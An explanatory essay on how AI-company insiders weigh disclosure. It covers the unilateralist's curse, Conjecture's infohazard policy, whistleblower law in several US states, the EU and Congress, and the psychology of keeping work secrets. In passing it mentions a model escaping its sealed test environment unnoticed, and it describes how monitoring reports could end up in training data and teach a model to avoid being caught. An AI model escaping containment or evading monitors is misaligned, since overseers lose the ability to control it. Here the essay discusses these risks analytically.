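An insider who answers the four questions alone may get them wrong, and she is rarely the only person who could release the information. Suppose ten people know a wording that defeats a model's safeguards, and publishing it would do more harm than good. Each decides alone and has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it harmless and publishing it. The chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so the chance that at least one publishes it is about 40%. With thirty people it is about 79%. In general, if each of *N* people has a chance *p* of making the mistake, the chance of a release is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. To keep the chance of a release at 5% with thirty people, each would have to make the mistake no more than about once in 585 such decisions.

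Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that a harmful action becomes more likely as more people are able to take it, even when everyone cares only about the common good and nobody is biased towards acting. In their model, each person's estimate of the action's value is the true value plus a random error, and anyone whose estimate is positive goes ahead. If the harm is as large as the typical error (one standard deviation), each person has about a 16% chance of misjudging the action as beneficial, and with four people the chance that somebody acts is about one half. The most optimistic person decides, even if the average estimate is accurate. Auctions have the same problem, because the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated what the goods were worth.

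The arithmetic assumes that people make their mistakes independently, but colleagues who have read the same memos and eat lunch together tend to make the same ones. If their judgments matched perfectly, the chance that any of the thirty would release the wording would be 5%, the same as for one person. In a real company, the chance is somewhere between 5% and the figure for independent mistakes.

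Until the late 1970s, only four governments were thought to know how a hydrogen bomb worked, and each had chosen to keep it secret. Then the staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism and published it because they believed that nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War. Bostrom and colleagues leave open whether this did more harm than good. They also describe the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who realised in 1939 that uranium could produce an enormous explosion and at first decided to tell no one. When war broke out, he told colleagues because he feared a German bomb, which started Britain's atomic bomb project. He later decided that he had overestimated the German threat.

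The simplest remedy is to consult others. People who compare evidence may find that the optimist has missed something, or that she is right. Consulting can spread the secret, but an insider can avoid most of that risk by asking colleagues who already have access, including at least one she expects to disagree with her.

Someone who can't consult the others who could release the information can still correct for the curse, as a careful bidder does by offering less than her own estimate. She asks what the release would be worth if she were the most optimistic of all the people who could make it. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how high her estimate should be before she acts, assuming that the release is as likely to be good as bad and that both its true value and people's errors in estimating it have a standard deviation of 1. A person deciding alone would act on any estimate above zero. If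 two people could act, each should do so only if her estimate is above 0.54, and if four could, only if it is above 1.

The remaining remedy is to defer to a group, by following an existing law or custom, holding a majority vote, or predicting how such a vote would go. A person may keep her own opinion so long as she doesn't act on it. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to stop research that combined DNA from different organisms until they could discuss its safety, and they settled on guidelines at the Asilomar conference the following February.

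The curse also works in reverse when any one person can block a release. If a safety report needs the approval of ten reviewers, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly judging a harmless report dangerous, at least one will stop it about 40% of the time. A company that adds reviewers to prevent leaks also becomes more likely to block a justified warning.

### The objection from justified warnings

Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents that revealed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was. Most people with clearance to read them presumably thought that leaking them would be wrong. If Ellsberg had imagined a vote among those people and deferred to it, he would have kept quiet. Bostrom and colleagues raise this objection themselves and admit that history doesn't clearly support their principle of deferring to such a vote. They suggest that people may remember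 the successes of lone dissenters better than the failures, and that the vote might include outsiders, many of whom would have wanted Ellsberg to publish.

*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* takes the objection further. Loyalty to friends, fear of lawsuits and hope of promotion already discourage people from acting alone, so a general rule of conformity would add to a pressure that is often too strong. According to the post, anyone who urges silence should point to a specific harm. One commenter adds that the curse assumes everyone is trying to judge what serves the common good, whereas many of those who kept the Pentagon Papers secret had taken part in what the papers revealed.

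The commenter's point applies to AI companies, where employees who own shares or who designed the safeguard that failed are not neutral judges of whether the public should hear about the failure. Some disclosures are also harder to undo than others. A researcher who exaggerates her fears can correct herself the next day, but nobody can take back a method for defeating a safeguard. She should therefore consult widely before releasing technical detail and give a doubtful colleague's objection a lot of weight. If she wants to say that the company skipped a safety test, a majority vote for silence among her colleagues is much weaker evidence that she should stay silent.

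### How organisations sort

Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) is an unusually detailed public example of how an AI organisation sorts information. Conjecture, a London start-up that worked on alignment, expected some of its research to produce ways of making AI more capable. It classed each project as secret, private or public. Only individuals on a written list could know about a secret project, while private projects were open to particular groups, such as the staff of another research organisation. The chief executive, Connor Leahy, acted as coordinator and had access to everything. Members of a project could publish private information only if they all agreed and a strong majority of trusted outsiders approved.

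Conjecture's policy covered only information that could speed up progress towards artificial general intelligence, such as code that trains networks faster. Staff could not reveal the company's interest in using a published technique for that purpose, since this would draw attention to the technique. The policy expressly excluded "PR hazards" and threats to the company's reputation.

Conjecture justified its lists with the same arithmetic as the unilateralist's curse. If each of thirty people has a 95% chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that all thirty do so is 21%. At 99% each it rises to 74%, and at 90% it falls to 4%. For a similar reason, the company advised employees not to tell their romantic partners about secret projects. An employee might be right to trust her own partner, but if everyone told their partners, she would also be relying on all her colleagues' partners.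 If she thought it worth the risk, she could ask the team to add her partner to the list.

The policy gave one person, Leahy, a great deal of power. *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*, by two anonymous writers, compares the policy to how hedge funds and classified research projects divide up information. Since only Leahy could see everything, the writers worried that employees might not know whether their company was making AI more dangerous. They also found Conjecture's later research plan hard to evaluate because the company withheld details under the policy.

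Conjecture had published the policy partly hoping that other organisations would adopt similar ones and find it easier to work together. By its own account, many people supported the idea, but no other organisation publicly committed to doing the same. In March 2026 Leahy announced that Conjecture was coming to an end, and he joined ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against the risk of extinction from AI.

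A newer proposal gives different audiences different amounts of detail. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, report on a workshop where 22 experts discussed how to estimate the risks of AI-assisted attacks and of losing control of AI. Participants favoured sharing the main lessons of such estimates widely and reserving detailed attack scenarios and numbers for trusted technical bodies. Each body's access could depend on its security clearance or legal duties. Under this scheme, the public might learn that AI has made a certain kind of cyberattack much easier, a government laboratory might learn which step had become easier, and only a few specialists might learn how the attack works. A company does something similar when it publishes a safety report with passages removed and gives a regulator the full text.

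Workshop participants also discussed dangers that nobody has yet fixed. People who reveal these dangers may face lawsuits or damage to their reputations, so participants suggested "safe harbour" rules to protect those who report in good faith. They also wanted an independent body to collect reports, and cited NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which arose because companies were reluctant to give data directly to regulators.

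These are proposals, and Jackson and colleagues list the design of disclosure tiers as a topic for further research. It matters who chooses the trusted bodies, because a company could pick friendly ones. The workshop's participants thought an organisation should not audit a developer it also sells services to, and the same rule would make sense for an organisation that decides what the public may hear.

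### Calling embarrassing facts hazardous

The main way to abuse this sorting is to call a fact dangerous when it is only embarrassing. Bostrom's catalogue of information hazards includes "embarrassment hazards", which cover damage to a company's reputation, so a company could truthfully call a failed safety test an information hazard. But the reason to withhold instructions for a weapon is that they could hurt other people, whereas news of the failed test would mainly hurt the company. Bostrom warns that restrictions on information have often served special interests, and that outsiders often have reason to be sceptical when insiders insist on secrecy.

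An outsider can look for signs that a company is using danger as an excuse for secrecy, even without seeing what it withholds. She can ask what kind of person could use the information, and to do what. A company can usually answer "a criminal could use it to get past our monitoring" without explaining how. She can then ask for the general fact without the details. If the company won't even say that its monitoring failed, the danger of describing how it failed doesn't explain the silence.

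Outsiders can also compare how the company treats good and bad news. Suppose it advertises that an unreleased model has found thousands of software flaws, but says that admitting to a broken alarm would help attackers. Attackers probably learn at least as much from the advertisement as they would from the admission. Outsiders can also check whether the company discloses a problem once it is fixed. If the company said it was waiting for a fix, and the fix came six months ago, it needs a new reason to stay silent.

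The best check is to let someone independent see the withheld material. The anonymous writers suggested that Conjecture show any hazardous details of its research plan to a small pool of trusted researchers. A reviewer bound to secrecy could read the material and tell the public only whether it would help an attacker. A company hiding an embarrassment would risk much more by agreeing to this than a company with a real hazard, whose risk would be small.

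Some facts are both embarrassing and dangerous, such as an alarm that still doesn't work, and a company may legitimately need a few weeks before it describes the fault. People can also become less frank when they expect publicity, as they do when they expect leaks. Bostrom cites a study of the committee that sets American interest rates, which found evidence that members voiced less dissent once they knew detailed transcripts of their meetings would become public. A company therefore has a good reason to keep the minutes of an argument about a model's safety private, but it can still publish the test results behind the argument.

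## What contracts and the law allow an employee to say

An employee may not be legally free to share a fact even if she decides it is safe to share. The First Amendment rarely helps her, because it restricts American governments, not private employers. Most of the limits on what she can say come from agreements she signs when she joins or leaves a company, and a few come from statutes that apply whatever she has signed.

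### Non-disclosure agreements and trade secrets

An AI worker usually signs a non-disclosure agreement before she sees anything secret. A typical agreement covers all the non-public information she learns through the job, however trivial, and still binds her after she leaves. It doesn't cover opinions based on public facts, so she can tell anyone that she puts the chance of catastrophe at 10%. Saying "I'm more worried since Tuesday's test" is less safe, because it reveals that there was a test and that it went badly.

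These agreements seldom make an exception for spouses. If she tells her husband that the alarm failed, she has probably broken her agreement, even if he never repeats it. The company would rarely find out, though the chance rises if he mentions the alarm to a friend. It could hardly show that it had lost money, but it could fire her. American courts generally let spouses keep their private conversations out of evidence, but that privilege doesn't release her from a promise to her employer.

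Trade-secret law applies alongside the contract. A trade secret is information that a company takes reasonable steps to keep secret and that is valuable because others don't know it. A cheaper way to train models qualifies. A list of failed experiments may qualify too, since a rival could save money by not repeating them. An employee's own estimate of the risk does not qualify. Telling a spouse about the training method is an unauthorised disclosure, and a much more serious one if the spouse works for a competitor.

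In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 allows a person to reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer if her only purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law. This exception doesn't mention dangers that break no law.

### Non-disparagement clauses and the OpenAI affair

A non-disparagement clause restricts opinion much more than a confidentiality clause does, since it covers criticism based on public facts. Companies often offer departing employees money to sign one. OpenAI went further and put at risk money that its employees had already earned.

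From at least 2017, OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it, according to the 2024 post *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*. In later years it threatened to take away the vested equity of those who refused, or to bar them from selling it. These were shares they had already earned, often worth millions of dollars. Anyone who signed and then broke the promise was liable for any damages OpenAI suffered. Signatories also had to keep the agreement's terms secret from "any other person", so outsiders could easily assume that those who stayed silent had no complaints.

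Read literally, that secrecy clause stopped a former employee from telling her husband why she couldn't talk about her old job. The ban on criticism was looser. It covered derogatory statements to any third party, including a husband, but only if they were made in a way "reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation", and a worried remark at dinner would be unlikely to meet that test.

Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, risked losing nearly $2 million by refusing to sign a non-disparagement agreement (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). After the journalist Kelsey Piper published the documents in May 2024, OpenAI backed down and e-mailed former employees to release them from the agreement. *Non-Disparagement Canaries* counted more than 500 people who might have signed, but only five who had publicly reported their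 release.

OpenAI told some recipients of the e-mails that it did not intend to enforce the agreement at all, but for others it lifted only the bans on criticism and on poaching staff and clients. One former employee who received the narrower version wanted to announce the change, but the agreement still forbade any mention of the clause that OpenAI had just lifted. The former employee asked the human resources department for permission and got it.

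It is unclear how much of this OpenAI could have enforced. One signatory, who later worked at METR, had always assumed that the agreement allowed reasonable, factual criticism, and had since received legal advice that it was probably unenforceable. In this person's experience, confidentiality agreements kept researchers quiet more than non-disparagement clauses did, because they cover any criticism based on something the critic saw inside the company. Companies can also put informal pressure on critics by losing interest in a joint research project or making life harder for the critics' former colleagues. OpenAI's reversal removed neither of these pressures.

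Since then, Kokotajlo has signed the "Right to Warn" letter, OpenAI has published its internal whistleblowing policy, and California has passed a law against contracts that stop certain AI employees from reporting danger to the authorities. But a company can still lawfully ask a departing employee not to criticise it in public, within limits that vary by state. Equity also still puts pressure on employees, even without a written threat. Employees who leave normally lose their unvested shares, and shares in a private company are hard to sell without its cooperation. The METR employee recalled that OpenAI had given staff only occasional chances to sell.

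### Securities law and classified work

Securities law has become a practical concern in 2026 because leading AI companies have been planning to sell shares to the public. The launch date of a much stronger model, or an accident serious enough to bring lawsuits, would often matter enough to investors to count as material non-public information. American insider-trading law also covers the shares of private companies. Confidential information an employee holds may affect other firms too. For example, investors in a listed company would want to know if a new model had found grave flaws in that company's software.

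An employee's opinion about extinction is not inside information, but advising someone to sell particular shares may well reveal some. Under American law, telling a spouse inside information is not an offence in itself. However, a rule of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the markets, generally treats spouses, parents, children and siblings as bound to keep such information confidential, so an employee's husband would break the law if he traded on it. She would also be liable if she told him so that he could trade.

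In the 1980s the financier Sanford Weill told his wife that he was trying to become chief executive of BankAmerica. She discussed the plan with her psychiatrist, Robert Willis, who bought shares in the bank and later pleaded guilty to insider trading. The Weills had done nothing illegal, but European law is stricter. For companies whose shares trade on EU markets, it forbids people to pass on inside information except in the normal course of their work, so telling a spouse can be an offence even if nobody trades.

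Some employees of frontier developers work on classified government projects. To get access, they sign a separate agreement with the government that binds them for life. It can be a crime to give classified information to anyone, including a spouse, who doesn't have both a clearance and a need to know it. These employees can give opinions about military AI as long as they don't reveal or confirm anything classified, but they may have to submit an article on the subject for official review.

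State law protects her less in this kind of work. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body. Its definition of catastrophic risk also excludes lawful activity by the federal government. She would have to use official channels, such as an agency's inspector general.

### What California protects

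California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars a frontier developer from retaliating against a "covered employee" for reporting a violation of the act's transparency rules, or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The developer also may not use a contract to prevent such reports. The employee is protected if she has reasonable cause for her belief and reports to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem, but these protections don't cover reports to journalists, relatives or the public.

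The definition of catastrophic risk is narrow. The developer's model must threaten to contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also take one of three forms:

- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- The model carries out a cyberattack, or acts in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight.
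- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

If the company punishes her anyway, she can sue, ask the court for a quick order to stop the retaliation, and recover her legal fees if she wins. The rule that helps her most is that once she shows her report probably contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her even if she had not made the report. Without this rule, retaliation is hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies.

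Large developers must also give covered employees a way to report anonymously inside the company. The person who reports gets a monthly update, and officers and directors see the reports every quarter, except that none of them sees a report that accuses them personally. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) counts the duty to tell employees about their rights among the act's strengths.

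The largest weakness of SB 53's whistleblower protections is that it is unclear whom they cover. A covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, a court could read those words to include anyone who works on information security, or only part of a safety team. The act excludes contractors, although companies often hire them to test models for flaws by attacking them. An earlier version protected contractors, but amendments removed that protection, according to a California Legislature analysis. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, which would not deter a company with revenue above $500 million, though a lawsuit might.

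### Grave dangers that break no law

Ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes and other violations, but much of what frightens AI employees is legal. One example is the tester whose model reached a computer outside its sealed environment when the alarm did not go off. If nobody was hurt and the model did not deceive its developer, the episode probably isn't a "critical safety incident" under SB 53, and the company may have broken no law by keeping quiet. Her protection then depends on whether she is a covered employee and whether one escape gives her reasonable cause to believe that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. She has to judge this before she reports, and a court may later disagree. The Institute for Law & AI fears that the high threshold will discourage people from reporting.

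California's gap is smaller than it appears because SB 53 makes some safety failures violations of law. A large developer must follow the safety framework it publishes and may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. An employee in any job who has reasonable cause to believe that the developer skipped a test promised in its framework can report it to the authorities under the state's general whistleblower law, without having to estimate how many people could die as a result. If the test wasn't in the framework, she would still face that harder question.

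New York protects more people, though through an older law. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, does not protect employees who report their employer, so they have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. The legal news site JD Supra explains that this law protects reports of danger to the public separately from reports of law-breaking. The Institute for Law & AI adds that it covers contractors and that a threat of significant harm to one person is enough for a report to be protected. An employee has two years to sue and can win lost future pay and punitive damages, according to Hogan Lovells' *New York dramatically expands whistleblower protection law with sweeping amendments*.

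Illinois will have both kinds of protection. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* (SB 315) copies much of California's wording on covered employees and adds a state agency to the permitted recipients of reports. It too takes effect on 1 January 2027, but it lacks California's special rule on proof. The state's general Whistleblower Act already protects any employee who reports what she believes in good faith to be a substantial and specific danger to a government agency, a supervisor or a board member. That Act doesn't require the danger to involve a minimum number of deaths.

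SB 315 also adds an unusual sentence to that general act, forbidding retaliation against an employee who in good faith discloses a violation of the new AI law. The sentence does not specify who must receive the disclosure, so an employee who told her husband or a journalist that the company had ignored its own safety framework might be protected. No court has yet interpreted the sentence, so relying on it would be risky.

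SB 53 protects employees whose contracts come under California law, so a colleague doing the same work for the same company in another state may have far weaker rights. Even the more generous laws require an employee to point to a specific danger, and a researcher who believes only that the whole industry is moving too fast would struggle to do that.

### Europe and the proposed federal law

The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive covers former staff, job applicants, contractors and shareholders as well as employees. It also protects whistleblowers' relatives who might suffer retaliation at work. SB 53 doesn't protect relatives in this way, and the Institute for Law & AI thinks this could deter employees from reporting in the San Francisco Bay Area, where both members of a couple often work in AI.

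The directive protects reports of breaches of EU law, which since August 2026 have included breaches of the EU's AI Act. That act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so a developer that ignores a grave danger will often be breaking the law. The gap in protection is therefore narrower than in most of the United States. A whistleblower can go straight to the authorities. She can go public if she has reported to them and they have not acted properly in time, usually within three months, or if she has reasonable grounds to think that the danger to the public is imminent or manifest. A confidentiality agreement cannot remove these rights. The directive does not protect an employee who confides in a spouse for comfort, because it covers reports of breaches and not private conversation in general. It also leaves the protection of classified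 information to other laws.

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, would fill much of the gap nationwide. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with colleagues from both parties. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report a violation of federal law, a security lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI, or a failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger. They could report to regulators, law enforcement, any member of Congress, or someone inside the company with authority to act.

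Under the bill, a person who suffered retaliation would complain first to the Department of Labor and could go to court if the department had not decided within 180 days. The remedies include reinstatement and twice the lost pay. No contract could waive these rights, including an exit agreement like OpenAI's. The bill would not protect someone who told a journalist. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) wants it to cover public disclosure when other reporting has failed or would be futile, or when the danger is serious and imminent. AIWI also proposes an explicit ban on using contracts to discourage reports, modelled on an existing SEC rule.

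The bill has wide support but has not passed. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office, reports that twenty-two groups wrote in favour of it. Grassley tried to pass it quickly by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) still described it as pending in early November. If it does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, someone will have to introduce it again. Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that they seem eager to investigate technology companies.

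Congress could also weaken state laws. A House proposal would override those on how developers build AI models, and the override would expire after three years unless Congress renewed it. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the office of Representative Lori Trahan, who co-wrote the proposal, expects the override to cover the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois.

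### Companies' own policies

Most employees who see a problem raise it inside the company first. About three-quarters of the people who received awards from the SEC's whistleblower programme had done so. An employee therefore needs to know who will read her report, whether it is really anonymous, and what happens if it is about her manager.

In July 2025 AIWI and a coalition of academics and whistleblowing groups asked AI companies to publish their internal whistleblowing policies, and then to publish figures on how well their reporting channels work. OpenAI was the only one of the six companies examined that had published its policy, and it did so after the row over its exit agreements. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Mistral were among the developers without a public policy, and no major AI company published data on outcomes. Some insiders told the campaigners that they did not understand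 or trust their employer's system. One felt uncomfortable even asking about it, which is a good reason to publish the policy where staff can read it without their employer knowing.

Publishing a policy would let lawyers find gaps in it and let job applicants compare employers, but it would not make the policy good. The campaigners did not grade the policies' quality. SB 53 requires a large developer to have an internal channel and to tell covered employees about their rights, but not to show the public how the channel works.

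### Whom an employee can tell

The table is a rough guide to US and EU law and no substitute for a lawyer. It assumes a current employee of a private company who has signed an ordinary non-disclosure agreement. "Protected" means a law shields her or a typical contract doesn't forbid the conversation. "Risky" means she may be breaking her contract, or may have no remedy if the company retaliates. "Barred" means a contract or a law forbids the conversation and the consequences could be severe.

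| Information | Her own lawyer | Therapist | Regulator | Board | Spouse | Journalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her opinion, based on public facts | Protected | Protected | Protected | Protected | Protected | Risky |
| Suspected law-breaking | Protected | Risky | Protected | Protected | Risky | Risky in the US, protected as a last resort in the EU |
| A grave danger that breaks no law | Protected when she seeks legal advice | Risky | Protected for some staff, risky for others | Protected for some staff, risky for others | Risky | Barred |
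| Trade secrets and technical detail | Protected for reporting a suspected violation, otherwise risky | Barred | Protected for reporting a suspected violation, otherwise risky | Protected if the report needs it | Barred | Barred |
| Unpublished facts that matter to investors | Protected when she seeks legal advice | Risky in the US, barred in the EU | Protected as part of a lawful report | Protected | Risky in the US, barred in the EU | Barred |
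| Classified information | Barred without clearance | Barred | Barred outside official channels | Barred without clearance | Barred | Barred |

A therapist's professional duty of confidentiality makes a leak less likely but does not change what the employee promised her employer. The employee can usually discuss her fear, her sleep and her wish to resign without describing the test that upset her, and she can do the same with a spouse.

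If she is thinking of saying more than that to anyone, she should first see a lawyer she has chosen herself, because the company's lawyers represent the company, even if they are friendly and discreet. She should do this before she copies any documents, since taking files can break the law even when reporting their contents would not.

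## What keeping work secret does to people and organisations

An employee who follows these rules may have to keep some secrets for years. Research by the psychologist Michael Slepian and his colleagues suggests that secrecy is harder on people when nobody is asking about the secret than when someone asks and they have to dodge the question.

### Hiding a secret and thinking about it

In *The Experience of Secrecy* (2017), Slepian, Chun and Mason define secrecy as the intention to keep information from someone, even if that person never asks. By this definition, a woman who has an affair on a business trip already has a secret on the flight home. Across ten studies and more than 13,000 secrets, the researchers compared how often people hid a secret during conversations and how often they thought about it when they had no need to hide it.

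Two of the studies each recruited 200 people online and asked about 38 common kinds of secret, such as a lie, a theft or an affair. The average person had about 13 of them and had never told anyone about five of them. In a month, people in the first of these studies hid each secret 1.8 times and caught themselves thinking about it 4.2 times. In the second, the figures were 2.4 and 4.8. The more often people thought about a secret, the worse they said it made their lives. Once the researchers accounted for this, how often people hid the secret made no detectable difference.

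The effect was small. Ten extra thoughts about a secret each month went with a drop of about a fifth of a point on a scale from −6 to 6. People also rated the harm from each secret themselves, so those who were already unhappy may have both brooded more and blamed the secret more. To separate the effect of secrecy from that of the event behind it, the researchers compared current secrets with ones that people no longer kept. People thought about the current ones roughly 1.6 more times a month.

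In *The Nature and Consequences of Mind-Wandering to Secrets*, researchers questioned 207 people repeatedly over a week. People felt worse when a secret came to mind unbidden, both at the time and about two hours later, but not when they thought about it on purpose. An employee who sits down to decide whether to report a failed alarm may therefore suffer less than one who keeps remembering it while cooking. *The New Psychology of Secrecy*, a review by Slepian (2024), reports that low mood in turn makes further unwanted thoughts more likely.

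### Secrets kept for an employer

People had chosen to keep these personal secrets, whereas employees are obliged to keep an employer's secrets and can lose their jobs for revealing them. In *Secrets at work*, Slepian, Anicich and Halevy (2024) examined such secrets in seven studies with 12,211 participants and found that keeping them makes people feel more isolated but also more important. Feeling isolated was associated with stress, and feeling important with a sense that the work is meaningful.

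The researchers used a 2016 survey of more than 8,000 American federal employees, about a third of whom handled national security secrets or had recently been asked to sign a non-disclosure agreement. On five-point scales, that third scored about 0.06 higher than their colleagues for stress, 0.13 higher for meaning, and about the same for job satisfaction.

In an experiment, 460 employees each recalled a secret that they kept either only from outsiders or also from some of their colleagues. Those who also kept it from colleagues felt more isolated, with an average score of 2.8 against 2.3, but did not feel more important.

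The evidence on stress is mixed. Secrecy directly predicted it in only three of the five studies that checked. In one of the other two, 771 people read job advertisements, some of which mentioned highly confidential information and non-disclosure agreements. People who read those advertisements expected more isolation, status and meaning from the job, but no more stress. People may therefore accept secretive jobs without expecting the stress that can come with them.

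### When the secret is about a danger to everyone

None of these studies looked specifically at people who believe their work might kill everyone, but the finding about unwanted thoughts probably applies to them. Slepian's explanation is that the mind keeps returning to unfinished business, and people never finish keeping a secret. For these people, the unfinished business also includes a danger that nobody has fixed.

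But secrecy may cause less of the distress for AI workers than for people who keep a secret from a partner. The 2017 studies found that thinking about such a secret made people feel inauthentic, and confessing could end that feeling. A tester who is afraid of the model she works on would still be afraid if her company published everything she knows. Confiding in someone could make her less lonely, but the model would be just as dangerous. Much of what frightens her is also already public, so unlike someone hiding an affair, she can talk about that part with anyone.

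The benefits of secrecy may not carry over to AI workers. The federal survey measured meaning partly by asking whether people's work supported a mission that was important to them. An AI worker who thinks her project makes the world safer might score highly. A colleague who has come to think the same project is reckless may feel ashamed, since people feel the most shame about secrets they consider immoral, according to Slepian's review. We can learn little about either worker from the average civil servant's job satisfaction.

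### Living beside the secret

In 1943 hundreds of families moved to Los Alamos, the secret laboratory in New Mexico where the Manhattan Project designed the atomic bomb. The physicist Robert Marshak told his wife Ruth, "I can tell you nothing about it." She kept asking where they were going and why, but he would not say. In her account, quoted in the Nuclear Museum's *Women and the Bomb* (2014), she compared herself to the pioneer women who followed their husbands west into unknown country. She saw the fence around the town as a symbol of the residents' isolation. John Williams, quoted in Los Alamos National Laboratory's *People of Wartime Los Alamos*, remembered that the wives lived in "uncertainty and sometimes fear" and never asked what their husbands were doing.

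Refusing to talk about the work did not always keep it secret. Phyllis Fisher, who was pregnant, joked to her husband Leon one evening that they should call the baby Uranium. He shouted at her never to mention that word again, and when she protested he clapped his hand over her mouth. She then looked up "uranium fission" in a dictionary and learned that it could produce an enormous explosion. CNM's *The History of New Mexico*, a college textbook, tells this story and also describes a five-year-old girl who decided the guards must be protecting the ducks on the local pond.

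Elsie McMillan, another physicist's wife, knew that the laboratory was building an atomic bomb. According to the Nuclear Museum's *Secrecy*, she was grateful to know because it helped her understand her husband's absences, long hours and worry.

These memories come from a few people in a fenced town during a war. The partner of an AI worker can usually keep her own job and friends, and can read about the company in a newspaper. But she can still notice a frightened reaction, as Phyllis Fisher did, and may imagine something worse than the truth.

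Among modern couples, secrecy seems to do less harm to those who get on well. People who brood over a secret they are keeping from a partner tend to have worse relationships, but Slepian's review suggests that the poor relationship comes first.

### Secrecy and long hours

Many partners of AI workers have a different complaint, that the work leaves too little time for home. In a 2026 article for Wired, Alessandra Ram wrote about being married to a company's head of AI while looking after their ten-month-old daughter. According to Longreads' summary, she also talks to other "sad wives", family therapists and a labour researcher named Rodgers. The husbands and other partners code at midnight and feel that stopping for five minutes means missing everything. Rodgers points out that someone who gives everything to work has less time for a partner and childcare, and the article describes the resulting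 imbalance at home as "predictably gendered".

Secrecy and long hours are separate strains on a family, and relieving one may leave the other in place. Ram's husband could tell her everything about his models and she would still be alone with the baby at midnight. Another employee could come home at five every day and still be unable to explain why she isn't sleeping. A couple can ask whether an evening together or an explanation would help more. If they most need the evening, a looser confidentiality agreement won't solve the problem. Families at Los Alamos faced both strains. Knowing about the bomb helped Elsie McMillan make sense of her husband's hours but did not shorten them.

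Researchers can also mistake the effects of long hours for the effects of secrecy. The federal survey measured stress partly by asking whether people put so much into their work that it harmed the rest of their lives. Slepian, Anicich and Halevy accounted for rank, age, remote work and other factors, but not for hours worked. If employees who keep secrets also work longer hours, those hours may explain some of their slightly higher stress.

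### Divided organisations

Managers usually want teams to share what they know, but a secrecy rule discourages this by punishing people who pass information between teams. This can create errors that no single person can see.

The physicist Richard Feynman described a danger created by secrecy in his lecture *Los Alamos from Below*. The plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, purified uranium for the bomb, but most of its workers didn't know what the uranium was for. The officers knew roughly how much it took to make a bomb and kept less than that in one place. But the plant was handling uranium in solution, and they didn't know that a much smaller amount is dangerous in water, which slows neutrons. Emilio Segrè, a physicist visiting from Los Alamos, noticed the problem. Feynman then insisted on explaining the physics to the plant's staff, who redesigned the process.

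An AI company could make the same kind of mistake. Suppose one team writes reports on how its monitoring catches misbehaving models, and another team, which isn't allowed to know about the monitoring, collects internal documents to train the next model. Even if both teams do their jobs properly, the reports can end up in the training data, and the new model can learn from them how to avoid being caught.

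Secrecy also stops people from checking their fears. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that studies the danger from superhuman AI, announced in 2018 that it would keep most of its new research private by default. Its internal secrecy had started earlier. A former researcher recalled that staff were told not even to ask each other what they were working on, because someone on a secret project might have to reveal that it existed. They were supposed to ask an executive, who could connect people with similar projects. A researcher who thought a colleague's project was dangerous, or who wanted to know whether her own worries were reasonable, would have had to go through that executive.

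Other people in the field disagreed about whether this was sensible. One called it "nuts", arguing that MIRI's researchers understood the danger better than almost anyone and needed to talk in order to think well. Another replied that armies and intelligence agencies tell even people they trust only what they need to know, because some trustworthy people will eventually let something slip. The first critic found this explanation useful and admitted to not having thought much about how to design an organisation. A third person argued that MIRI had to set its rules in advance, because by the time it knew it had a dangerous secret, it might be too late.

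Another argument for secrecy was that if MIRI hoped to build a powerful AI itself, it had to hide its progress from intelligence agencies that might steal the work. But the person who made this argument doubted that a group whose researchers couldn't talk to each other would outpace a company like DeepMind. In late 2020 MIRI reported that its main private line of research had largely failed. That doesn't show that secrecy caused the failure, but the staff had borne the harms of secrecy to protect ideas that turned out to be much less useful than they had hoped.

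Even good reasons for need-to-know rules don't justify forbidding employees from asking whether a project is safe. A company can restrict access to the details of a training method and still let any employee ask a safety reviewer who has seen them whether she has concerns.

### Remedies

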